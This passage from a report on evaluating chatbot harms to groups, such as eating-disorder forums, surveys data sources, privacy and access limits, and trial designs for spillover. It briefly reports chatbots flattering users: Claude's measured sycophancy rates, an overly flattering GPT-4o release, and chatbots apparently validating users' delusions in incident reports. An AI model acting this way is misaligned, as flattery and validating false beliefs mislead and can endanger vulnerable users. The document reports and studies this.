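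California requires self-driving car companies to report every collision and the miles they drive each year, which makes it possible to check a database of incidents built from news stories against official records. The database's monthly incident counts barely correlated with the official collisions (0.12). The two sources put a month in the same phase 15% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance. News coverage missed most of the changes that mattered to regulators. Coverage that tracks car crashes this poorly is unlikely to track changes in how people eat.

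Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the data as one input. They also applied the method to deepfakes, which have no official count. The adjusted signal rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count did. But they measured use by counting GitHub stars, which software developers use to bookmark projects, and stars may have little to do with how many deepfakes people make. The full set of rules classed deepfakes as "mitigated", but the team used its own judgement to change the label to "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention had reduced the risk.

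### What the companies see

Developers have the most complete record of direct exposure. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated the share of weekly users and of messages that showed possible signs of three problems:

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
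| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for messages also includes signs that are less explicit than those counted in the figure for users. The three categories don't include eating disorders, although OpenAI could presumably measure them the same way.

ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026. If 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be 1.35 million people a week. This figure counts people who may be in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have had such thoughts anyway, and some may have received useful help.

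False alarms matter here, as they do for classifiers of harmful posts. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged just 0.07% of users, almost half of the 0.15% it flagged would be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges this problem. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also warns that later figures may not be comparable because its definitions will change. To detect a trend, the company would have to run the old and new definitions side by side for a while.

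Anthropic has published figures on other problems. It had a Claude model rate conversations for their potential to disempower users, for example by confirming a self-diagnosis without caveats, and checked the ratings against human labels. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort a user's sense of reality, 1 in 2,100 to distort their value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions. These rates are per conversation, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figures, which are shares of weekly users. A person who talks to a chatbot every night could account for many conversations but would count as only one weekly user.

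Anthropic's research on emotional conversations comes closer to covering eating disorders. Anthropic reports that Claude resisted the user's request in fewer than 10% of coaching or counselling chats, usually for safety reasons, as when it refused to give dangerous weight-loss advice. But this figure covers all reasons for resisting and doesn't show how often Claude failed to resist when it should have. The company also runs a classifier that looks for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm in live conversations and shows the user a link to crisis services. Anthropic has described how the classifier works but not how often it triggers. Even that count would need careful interpretation, because the classifier also flags fiction about suicide.

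Monitoring can help developers fix a problem in later models. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear, in 9% of conversations where users sought guidance and in 25% of those about relationships. It based training examples on the situations where this happened most, and the next model was sycophantic half as often in relationship conversations. A similar study of diet questions could find the requests that members of a group copy from one another, but it couldn't track the replies once users took screenshots of them.

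### Incident reports

An incident report starts with somebody who believes that an AI system caused harm. Such reports can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to test for, but not how common those harms are.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. Removing duplicates and reports with too little detail left 185, with 95 from the affected people and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Two raters with clinical experience coded each report. They found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of these the chatbot had apparently validated the belief. Four reports described a death by suicide.

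Only two of the 185 reports mentioned an eating disorder, and the affected people submitted both themselves. This is weak evidence that such harm is rare, because people with delusions and their families had more reason to find this group. The form for relatives and friends also listed psychosis, delusions, anxiety and addiction as types of harm, but left eating disorders to be entered under "other". A form intended to detect eating disorders should ask about them directly.

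How often reports mention isolation also depends on who submits them. Relatives and others described isolation in 84% of their reports, compared with 31% of first-hand reports. They may notice a withdrawal that the person does not, or they may report only the most serious cases. If the proportion of first-hand reports changed from year to year, isolation could appear to rise or fall even if users were no more or less isolated. Evaluators should therefore track first-hand and other reports separately.

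The dates also need careful interpretation. In most of the 86 reports that gave a start date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o that April, but also that chatbot use was growing. The timing of the form may also have affected this pattern, since people who find a form in August 2025 are more likely to describe something recent. The team presents the reports as an early signal, not as evidence of prevalence or cause.

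Public databases have their own problems because they collect news stories. Mengesha and colleagues searched the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, for US cases that matched their question about self-harm. They found eight in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots, one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025.

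In a second database, the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harms rose from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of the increase, and one was OpenAI's own statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. A company that publishes such a figure can therefore look far more dangerous than one that doesn't.

### Health records

Clinical notes avoid some of these biases because patients do not have to report a chatbot to anyone. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of almost 54,000 psychiatric patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). Two researchers judged from the notes that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these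 patients, including 11 whose delusions worsened and five whose eating disorders did. Those five had become fixated on tracking their food with a chatbot's help.

These figures don't establish the risk of harm, either to psychiatric patients in general (38 out of 54,000, or 0.07%) or to those who use chatbots (38 out of 126, or 30%). Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so nobody knows how many of the 54,000 used one, and staff may have been more likely to write down a chatbot's name when something had gone wrong. The notes also recorded benefits. Thirty-two patients used chatbots to understand their symptoms, for informal therapy or for company, and 20 used them for practical tasks.

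The number of notes describing possible harm rose over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, attributes part of the rise to staff becoming more aware of chatbots, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. He also believes that the notes reveal only a small part of the problem. Both could be true, so the trend is hard to interpret. The researchers state that the study does not establish cause.

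That caution is missing from OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), the incident monitor's entry on the study. Its AI-generated text states that chatbot use "directly led" to worse mental health. Anyone who counts the entry as an incident would record 38 uncertain cases as one confirmed harm. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes more careful wording. It defines such an event as an unintended negative outcome that follows interaction with a digital system, and leaves the cause open until somebody has studied it.

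A clinic could improve on the Danish study with little extra work by asking every new patient whether they had used a chatbot for advice about food, and whether they had followed chatbot advice that came from someone else. The answers would supply the missing denominator. With the second question, the clinic would also find patients like the evening readers, whose records would otherwise not mention a chatbot.

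### Surveys and public posts

Surveys can reach people who have neither used a chatbot nor seen a doctor. In April 2026, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) surveyed people with experience of eating disorders about social media. NEDA's *Social Media, Eating Disorders, and Self-Harm Risk* presents 2,670 responses, 2,344 from people with an eating disorder and the rest from professionals and caregivers. Only 1,164 respondents completed the survey.

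The main finding was that 82% of respondents with an eating disorder said social media had triggered disordered thoughts or behaviours. Elsewhere the association uses the same figure for people who had restricted, binged or purged after seeing such content, which is a more serious claim. Neither version can be generalised to all social media users, or even to all people with eating disorders, because the association opened the survey to anyone with a stake in the subject, and people whom social media had hurt had more reason to answer.

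Comparisons within the sample are more useful, though self-selection can distort them too. People who said social media had triggered their symptoms spent about as much time online as those who said it had not, but they were twice as likely to find posts about bodies hard to avoid and more than four times as likely to have joined a private group for dieting or thinspiration. A monitor that recorded only hours of use would not have detected this difference, yet companies often report time. OpenAI said in October that fewer than 2% of teenagers interact with ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Even so, one short request could produce a plan that a whole group reads.

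NEDA also asked how peers respond when someone posts about extreme dieting, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, which comes close to measuring normalisation. Peers normalised the post in 22% of cases and encouraged it in 5%. They discouraged it in 18%, offered sources of support in 16% and reported it in 5%. By these figures, helpful responses (39%) outnumber harmful ones (27%), although NEDA concludes that the harmful ones substantially outweigh the helpful. The heaviest users reported more normalisation than the lightest (30% compared with 4%), so the balance may be worse in the groups that most need monitoring.

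The survey did not cover chatbots. The association could repeat it and ask respondents whether they had seen a diet plan from a chatbot, who had shown it to them and what they did next. To measure a trend reliably, the association would need to recruit people the same way each time and preferably survey some of the same people again. Otherwise, a news story about chatbots and eating disorders could create an apparent trend by attracting different respondents.

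Public posts provide a dated record of what members shared and how others reacted, which a survey cannot. Identifying where a plan came from depends on members saying so or on detectors that make mistakes, so a change in the count may only reflect a change in disclosure. The table compares the five sources.

| Source | What it can detect | What it misses | Available denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
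| Provider logs | Requests and replies | Screenshots, other people's reactions, later health | Conversations or weekly users |
| Public posts | Sharing, praise and warnings | Silent readers, private groups, unlabelled advice | Posts or accounts, and views if the platform supplies them |
| Incident reports | New or severe kinds of harm | Slow, common or embarrassing harms | None |
| Repeated surveys | Beliefs, symptoms and indirect exposure | People who do not answer, very rare events | People invited and people who answered |
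| Health records | Treated illness | Untreated illness, advice that patients do not mention | All patients, if staff ask every one |

Surveys are the best main source for group harm because only surveys collect data on both exposure and health from people who never used the model. The other sources can serve as checks. For example, if a survey shows a rise in strict dieting, usage figures can show whether more people were asking for diet advice at the time, and posts can show whether group members were sharing the answers.

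### Hidden groups and the cost of watching them

When members change their spelling to avoid moderators, researchers also miss their posts, so a model trained on a community's language, like the one Chu and colleagues built, would need regular retraining. Private groups are even harder to monitor. If the number of public posts falls, an evaluator should check whether surveys show the same fall before concluding that anything has improved, since members may only have moved to a chat server that researchers cannot read.

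Closer monitoring intrudes on users' privacy. To count conversations about eating disorders, a company has to infer a health condition from messages that the user believed were private. People may stop asking for help if they expect someone to read what they write. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, from the journalism organisation Pulitzer Center, describes a very small team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. Users in that position lose privacy without reliably getting timely help.

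Privacy rules also conflict with the study of small groups. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) lists the harms the company tries to prevent when it shares data with outsiders. One is revealing something sensitive about the members of a small, recognisable group, which is what a study of Leah's 50 companions would do. The company therefore drops any category with too few people in it, but readers can sometimes still infer what was dropped. If 70 of 100 conversations are listed as low frustration and 29 as medium, a reader can work out that the hidden one was high.

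Evaluators can reduce this conflict by pooling data from many forums, collecting no names and publishing only totals. But if a survey is anonymous, they may be unable to find someone whose answers suggest immediate danger.

### Who can obtain the data

Outside researchers have mostly depended on companies' goodwill. In 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote questions, and Claude answered them for a sample of about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received counts and short descriptions but never saw a conversation. They could publish unfavourable findings, but Anthropic chose the partners, reviewed every description before release and removed details of how users had evaded its safeguards.

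Researchers could use such a system to ask whether a user mentions a plan that a friend got from a chatbot or pastes in a prompt from a forum. The question must allow the answer "nothing relevant", because Anthropic warns that Claude will otherwise report something relevant in every conversation. Claude's descriptions also tend to overstate safety problems. Each study draws a new random sample, so researchers cannot follow the same people to see whether their requests become more extreme.

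OpenAI lets researchers download data on ChatGPT use, which could help supply the denominators for rates of harm. But its published usage shares cover only users over 18, and many of the people most at risk from eating disorders are younger.

Reporting laws do little to help detect group harm. The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to national authorities, and those involving the most powerful general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues explain that no authority has to combine or publish these reports. The act and its code of practice for general-purpose models also require some companies to monitor their products after release, but neither specifies how to analyse the results. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, cover only a handful of developers, and only events such as catastrophes,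 security breaches and loss of control, so they would not cover a gradual change in how a forum's members eat. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

A second California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots. As enacted in October 2025, it requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. Those counts concern suicide and self-harm, not eating disorders, and will depend on how readily each company shows a referral. An operator that improved its detection would report more referrals even if its product had not become more dangerous.

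The EU's Digital Services Act is more promising for studying how advice spreads between people. It lets approved researchers request non-public data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks in the EU, including risks to health and to children. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. The data could include how many people saw a screenshot of a chatbot's advice and whether the platform's recommendation system had promoted it. Researchers can request a chatbot's logs this way only if the EU has designated the chatbot, or its search function, as a very large service.

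Neither kind of access would let researchers match a reply in a chatbot's logs to the screenshot on a platform, since different companies usually hold the two records. Researchers could match them if volunteers exported their chat histories and shared them along with their posts. People who agree to this will differ from those who refuse, and researchers would need consent to use anything other members had written. But data from even a few hundred volunteers could provide a first estimate of how often people post the diet advice they receive.

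## Choosing a study design that detects effects on other people

A survey can show that a group has become more ill since its members began using a chatbot, but not that the chatbot caused the change. Researchers usually test for this with a randomised trial. They assign the product at random, so homophily cannot explain a difference between the people who get it and those who don't. But when people affect one another, even a well-run trial can measure the effect on users accurately and still miss most of the harm.

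### Why an ordinary trial can miss spillover

Suppose that using a chatbot for diet advice raises a person's symptom score by 2 points, and that the score rises by 3 more if the rest of the group uses it too. Suppose also that this second effect is proportional to g, the share of other members who use the chatbot. With a equal to 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user, a member's score is:

Y(a, g) = Y(0, 0) + 2a + 3g

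An experimenter now gives the chatbot to a random half of the group. Everyone's score rises by 1.5 points because of other people, and the users' scores rise by another 2. Users end up 3.5 points worse and non-users 1.5 points worse. The experimenter subtracts the non-users' change from the users' and reports an effect of 2 points, but scores would rise by 5 if the whole group used the chatbot.

The 2-point difference correctly measures how using the chatbot affects one person while everyone else's behaviour stays the same. But non-users don't show what life would be like without the chatbot, because other people's use affects them too. If the direct effect were zero, the experimenter would find no difference between users and non-users, even though the group would be 3 points worse if everyone used the chatbot.

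Recruiting people who don't know each other avoids the contamination but leaves no spillover to observe. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested whether regular use would harm or help people's relationships by assigning them to three weeks of either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or doing a control task without AI. Comparing users with non-users can address that question for the users, but it cannot show how their friends fared.

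### Assigning whole groups

In a cluster-randomised trial, the experimenter gives the chatbot to everyone in some groups and to nobody in others. In the invented example, scores rise by 5 points in the groups with the chatbot and by 0 in the groups without it, so comparing them gives the full effect.

This works only if the groups don't affect one another, but online groups often do, because people belong to several at once and share screenshots between them. If the groups without the chatbot picked up a fifth of the possible spillover from outside, their scores would rise by 0.6 points and the estimate would fall to 4.4.

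Schools have clearer boundaries. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), an entry in a public register of trials, describes a study of social media limits for pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford, England. The researchers plan to recruit about 4,500 pupils in 30 to 36 year groups at 10 to 12 schools. For six weeks, half the year groups will have an app that limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it overnight. The others will have the same app without the limits. The main outcome is anxiety, but the team will also measure body image and social comparison, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*. The team expects to finish the analysis by mid-2027.

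Digital Watch's *UK study tests social media restrictions on children’s mental health* explains that whole year groups get the same condition so that the trial can capture social effects among peers. A pupil may find the limit easier to live with if all their friends have it too than if they are the only one missing the conversation. Each school will have year groups in both conditions, which prevents differences between schools from distorting the result. The drawback is that siblings and friends in different years may spread some of the effect between conditions. Restricted pupils can also still use WhatsApp, which the team didn't restrict because families rely on it. That is sensible for a trial of social media limits, but a trial of chatbot advice would have to consider that pupils could forward screenshots to another year group.

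Comparing whole groups measures the total effect but not how much of it passed between people. An evaluator can recover part of this information by asking members, before the trial begins, whether they use chatbots. Suppose some forums get a safer version of a chatbot and others keep the current one. Members who said they never used a chatbot should have the same outcomes in both sets of forums unless the safer version affected them through other people. The evaluator has to ask before assigning versions, because the version a forum gets may affect who starts using it.

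### Varying the share of a group that gets the chatbot

A two-stage design separates the effects more fully by using chance twice. The experimenter first draws the share of each group that will get the chatbot, then draws the individual members. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, call this a randomised saturation design. With four different shares, the invented example would give these rises in symptom scores:

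| Share of members with the chatbot | Users | Non-users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No users | 0 | Cannot compare |
| One-third | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Two-thirds | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 5 | No non-users | Cannot compare |

An ordinary trial gives only the last column, which stays at 2 whatever the share. The spillover appears among the non-users, whose scores rise from 0 to 2 as more of their companions get the chatbot. The design can also show whether the rise is steady. If non-users' scores hardly changed at one-third and then jumped at two-thirds, the group would look more like one where people start dieting only once enough others have.

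Baird and colleagues assume that spillover stays within groups and that the average outcome depends on how many members get the treatment, not on which ones. Random selection makes the second assumption reasonable for an average, but that average can hide large differences in a community where a few people get most of the attention. The estimated effect would apply when typical members get the chatbot, but could be far too low for a plan posted by a widely admired member.

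The experimenter also has to know what share of the whole group is offered the treatment. Baird and colleagues mention a study that sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and offered the treatment to 80% of those households, so the true share was only 20%. It is easy to make the same error in a forum by counting only the members who post. If 50 members post and 450 only read, giving a chatbot to 40 of those who post reaches 80% of the posters but only 8% of all members.

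In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied a programme that helped young, educated job seekers in 235 French local labour markets. They randomly assigned each market a share of job seekers to help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose who would get the help. Eight months later, those who got it were more likely to have a stable job. But the gains did not last, and they seemed to come partly at the expense of job seekers without the help, so the programme had very little net benefit. An ordinary trial would have exaggerated the benefit, because its comparison group would have been missing out on jobs that went to people in the programme.

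Two-stage designs can leave few people in the most informative cells. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) re-examines an experiment in Malawi that offered cash to none, a third, two-thirds or all of the schoolgirls in each area. The analysis included 200 girls in the 14 areas with no offers and 135 girls without an offer in the nine areas where a third of girls got one. It included only 44 girls without an offer in the nine areas where two-thirds got one, although spillover should be easiest to see there. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, the paper reshuffles the shares of girls offered cash among areas of the same type and recalculates the difference each time. This method is useful for an evaluator with only a few dozen groups.

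Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, used the two-stage design to study a chatbot at a Chinese hospital. They randomly chose 117 physicians whose patients might get access and 62 whose patients would not. For the first group, they offered the chatbot before half of the appointments. The chatbot usually added cautions when it mentioned medicines but nearly always recommended tests without cautions. In line with this advice, the share of patients with access who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from a baseline of 87%, and the share who had a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%.

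Physicians who saw these patients might have started to treat all their patients differently. To check, the team compared patients without access who saw one set of physicians with those who saw the other, and found no significant differences. Any gap between the two sets of physicians also disappeared as soon as the trial ended.

Of the chatbot studies, this one comes closest to the design an evaluator of group harm would need, but its null result is only weak evidence about Leah's group. Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had access, or about 9% of all visits to the exposed physicians. Any effect on other patients also had to pass through a physician's habits, whereas Leah's companions read one another's plans every evening.

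### How many groups a trial needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of people who pass a cut-off for disordered eating. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it is not. If people did not affect or resemble one another, each arm would need:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,830 people

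The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Members of a group do resemble one another, however, so the hundredth member adds less information than the first. The within-group correlation measures this resemblance as the share of all variation that lies between groups. With a correlation of 0.02 and 100 people in each group, the sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

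1 + (100 − 1) × 0.02 = 2.98

Each arm then needs 3,830 × 2.98, or about 11,400 people, so even a correlation that looks negligible nearly triples the sample. With 115 groups in each arm, the whole trial would have 230 groups and 23,000 people.

| People in each group | Groups per arm if the correlation is 0.02 | Groups per arm if it is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 150 | About 265 |
| 100 | About 115 | About 230 |
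| 1,000 | About 80 | About 195 |

Surveying more people in each group helps little. With a correlation of 0.02, surveying ten times as many people per group reduces the number of groups needed only from 115 to about 80. The evaluator should estimate the correlation from earlier surveys of similar groups, because if the evaluator guessed 0.02 and the true value were 0.05, the trial would have only half the groups it needed.

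Detecting the effect on non-users alone is harder. Suppose half of each group of 100 gets the chatbot, and the share of non-users who pass the cut-off rises from 10% to 11%. With 50 non-users to survey in each group, the evaluator would need about 580 groups per arm. Low take-up also increases the sample needed. If only 17% of people used the chatbot they were offered, as in the hospital trial, and the 2-point rise shrank in proportion, the evaluator would need a sample more than 30 times as large.

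A trial needs fewer people when it measures a continuous score instead of a yes-or-no outcome. If the within-group correlation in the Bradford trial were 0.02, its 4,500 pupils would give it 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. Adjusting for pupils' scores at the start would let it detect a smaller difference. Few evaluators could recruit hundreds of comparable eating-disorder forums, so a trial that measures symptom scores in school year groups is a more realistic starting point.

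### When a product reaches some groups first

Sometimes a company's release schedule creates comparison groups that an experimenter would otherwise have to set up. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages before it opened to the public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin combined its arrival dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey.

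Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the average symptom score rises from 10 to 13 at a college that gets Facebook and from 8 to 9 at one still waiting for it. The first college was already worse off, but that difference doesn't affect the estimate. Its score rose by 3 points while the other's rose by 1, so the estimated effect of Facebook is 2 points.

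The estimate is right only if both colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook, an assumption known as parallel trends. Selective colleges got Facebook earlier and their students had worse mental health to begin with, which gave reason to doubt the assumption. Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that the colleges' trends had diverged before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college in the same survey who had been exposed for different lengths of time, which avoids assuming that different colleges would have followed the same trend.

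A staggered release can also bias a simple analysis. Once most colleges have Facebook, the analysis starts comparing the late colleges with the early ones. If the harm grows with time, students at the early colleges are still getting worse, so the harm at the late colleges looks smaller than it is. Braghieri and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with newer methods that leave out these comparisons. The newer methods showed an effect that increased over time, whereas the simple one showed a fairly constant effect.

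Overall, Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The team estimates that this corresponds to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The effect is about half the smallest effect that the Bradford trial could reliably detect under the assumption above, so even a large trial could miss a small harm to a whole population.

The survey did not ask who used Facebook, so the 0.085 estimate combines the effect on users with any effect on students whose friends used it. Where Facebook was available, about 85% of students had accounts. If the whole effect had fallen on the other 15%, their mental health would have had to worsen by 0.57 standard deviations, which the team considers implausible. The effect on severe depression (0.07) was also close to the effect on depression in an earlier experiment that paid individuals to stop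 using Facebook (0.09). This is weak evidence that most of the harm came from a student's own use, because the two studies differ in period, population and method.

The estimates for anorexia and bulimia were close to zero, which is a reason not to assume that a popular technology will increase eating disorders just because it encourages comparison. But the Facebook of 2005 lacked many later features, and asking students whether they had experienced anorexia or bulimia could miss a change in ordinary dieting. The study also found that Facebook changed what students believed about their peers' drinking, with no sign that it changed how much they themselves drank. This supports asking about perceived norms and behaviour separately.

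Chatbots are harder to study this way because new models usually reach most countries at about the same time, and people who lack one can use another. Safeguards offer a better opportunity because a developer could release a new one, such as a safeguard for diet questions, to regions or school systems in random order. All of them would eventually get the safeguard, and the random order would make the assumption of parallel trends much easier to defend.

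### Before and after a sudden change

If a change reaches everyone on the same day, an evaluator can compare a group with its own past. An interrupted time series uses measurements from before the change to predict what would have happened next, then asks how far the later measurements depart from the prediction. In its simplest form, the expected value on day t is:

α + βt + D × (θ + ψt)

D is 0 before the change and 1 from day zero onward. The first two terms continue the earlier trend, θ is the immediate jump, and ψ is the change in the trend afterwards. Comparing only the averages before and after the change would not distinguish a jump from a trend already under way.

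Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, used this design to study what happens when a company changes or removes a chatbot that people treat as a companion. Their examples include OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 and Character.AI's decision to bar users under 18 from open-ended chat. They collected 30 such events and had enough data to analyse 19, using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. To account for wider changes in mood, they also tracked three communities, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, that the events did not directly affect.

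When the change took effect, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1% on average, compared with 5.8% for stress and 11.5% for suicidal thoughts. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 25%. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%. The increase in suicidal expression was larger when the company removed or severely restricted something that users relied on for the relationship. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations.

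Half of the 30 events happened for safety or regulatory reasons, so a safeguard can itself cause distress. An evaluator studying a new restriction on diet advice should look for distress as well as the intended benefit.

The result has several weaknesses. For most types of event, Do and colleagues included a change only if there was a record of users reacting badly, which favours events with a visible effect. They also measured posts rather than people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 daily posts express distress, and a ban prompts 30 unhappy members who seldom post to write one distressed post each. The share of distressed posts would rise from 2% to nearly 5%, even if those members were just as unhappy before the ban. And if users go to the mental health forum for comfort, distress would rise in one of the comparison communities and hide part of the effect.

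The choice of comparison group can matter as much as the method. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared changes among Reddit users of companion chatbots with changes in three control groups. The chatbot users began posting more often than one of these groups but did not differ significantly from another. An evaluator should choose the comparison before seeing the results, or report every comparison, as that paper does.

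Age limits create a similar problem. Australia's ban on social media for children under 16 took effect in December 2025. Comparing 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds afterwards could understate the ban's effect, because many of them are friends. If the ban changes what the younger ones talk about, it may also change the older ones, which would shrink the difference between the two groups, as in the half-and-half trial.

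### A Reddit experiment that measured spillover

Whole groups are expensive to study, so a researcher may prefer to change something for one member and record how others respond. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) used this design on Reddit between April 2025 and January 2026 to test whether an award from a person or a bot would encourage people to contribute more, and whether the effect would spread to others.

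The team chose 12 large forums on general subjects such as personal finance and books, avoiding politics and mental health. They selected 2,442 recent posts and comments by relatively inexperienced users and randomly assigned each to one of nine conditions. In one condition, the team only observed. In the other eight, the writer received a small award with a short message. The sender looked like either a person or an openly labelled bot, and the message praised the writer's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the award was a lottery prize.

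They measured direct effects by what the recipient wrote over the next 12 hours. To measure spillover, they counted the votes and replies that other people gave to those contributions and recorded the length of the replies.

None of the awards made recipients write significantly more than the control group. Recipients who won a bot's lottery wrote less (p = 0.009 for total length) and in a less positive tone (p = 0.037). Many recipients sent a private thank-you message, far more often to the apparent person than to the bot, so they had evidently noticed who was praising them.

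The only sign of spillover was that people praised for their moral integrity by an apparent person later received more votes on their contributions than the control group did (p = 0.048). With eight kinds of award and three measures, about one of the 24 comparisons with the control group would look significant by chance. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for this but reported uncorrected figures, and they acknowledge that the effect disappears under a stricter test. The negative results for the bot's lottery also come from uncorrected tests, so they need repeating too.

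The experiment may have been too small to detect weak effects. Each condition had only 263 to 275 contributions, and activity on Reddit comes in unpredictable bursts. An earlier Reddit experiment with a larger sample and only two conditions found that awards did encourage people to contribute, though it used anonymous awards under an older system. Receiving an award is also a much weaker experience than receiving a diet plan one requested.

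Still, the study shows why evaluators should not simply assume that an effect spreads. Oda and colleagues tested the first step, whether praise changes the people who receive it, and found almost no effect. Someone who assumed that praise spreads could have multiplied its supposed effect by the number of readers and predicted a large change across the forums. An evaluator of chatbot advice should likewise confirm that the advice changes the person who receives it, or what that person posts, before estimating how far the change spreads.

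To use the same approach with Leah's group, a researcher would need a better measure of spillover. Votes and replies measure how people react to the recipient, but not whether they change their own behaviour. The researcher could follow the people who replied and record whether they later asked for the prompt, posted stricter plans or encouraged someone to seek help.

### Testing safeguards instead of harms

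Giving people dangerous diet advice would be unethical, so an evaluator can instead assign something that should reduce harm and give the comparison group the current product with all its existing protections. The UK government's *Social media restriction pilots Final Report* describes a study like this, which tested three restrictions against a control group. The restrictions were a 15-minute daily limit for each app, an overnight curfew and the complete removal of social media apps.

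A two-stage trial of a safer chatbot could detect spillover without exposing anyone to additional harm. The evaluator would give the safer version to none, half or all of the chatbot users in each group. If users who kept the current version did better in groups where half had the safer version than in groups where nobody did, the benefit must have reached them through other people. They might have seen fewer harmful plans or more helpful advice, so the evaluator would also need to classify what group members shared. The trial would measure the harm the safer version prevents, which may be only part of the harm the current version causes.

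Safeguards can carry risks too, and the registry entry for the Bradford trial lists several: pupils may lose social contact, fear missing out or face bullying because they were left out of events. An independent committee should therefore review the results during a trial and apply stopping rules that the researchers wrote before it began. In a trial with 115 groups of 100 in each arm, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 percentage points. The committee might stop the trial if disordered eating became at least 2 percentage points (roughly three standard errors) more common with the new version.

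The researchers need a way to contact participants and a clinician who can respond quickly when someone's answers suggest immediate risk, because waiting for the average to change could leave that person in danger. They should also tell participants in advance when they would break confidentiality.

Consent is harder to arrange when the effects pass between people. Oda and colleagues had ethical approval but did not ask for consent because they wanted a realistic setting. Their accounts looked human but were automated, and the praise did not depend on what the recipient had written. They plan to explain the experiment in a public Reddit post. They decided that collecting more data would be hard to justify when the awards seemed to bring no benefit. That approach may be defensible for a small award in a forum about household tips, but it would not be in a pro-eating-disorder community, where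 a message from a stranger could do real harm.

*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) shows that researchers can run an experiment on Reddit with consent. The team invited users who had posted toxic comments and randomly assigned the volunteers to either talk to a chatbot or join a control group. The conversations did not measurably reduce toxic behaviour. Volunteers may differ from people who refuse, but this does not bias the comparison between the two groups, because both contained only volunteers.

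Consent from each participant still leaves out people who read the forum in the evening, who may be affected by a trial without joining it. Before a trial in a forum, researchers could consult its moderators and people who have had eating disorders, and post a notice that explains the study. During the trial, they could collect no data from members who object. The notice might change how people behave, but it would do so in every group.

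### Matching the design to the question

The best design depends on what the evaluator wants to know and what the developer, platform or school will allow.

| Question | Access needed | Design | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does a safeguard affect the people who use it? | Permission to assign individuals who do not know one another | Ordinary randomised trial | Participants do not affect one another |
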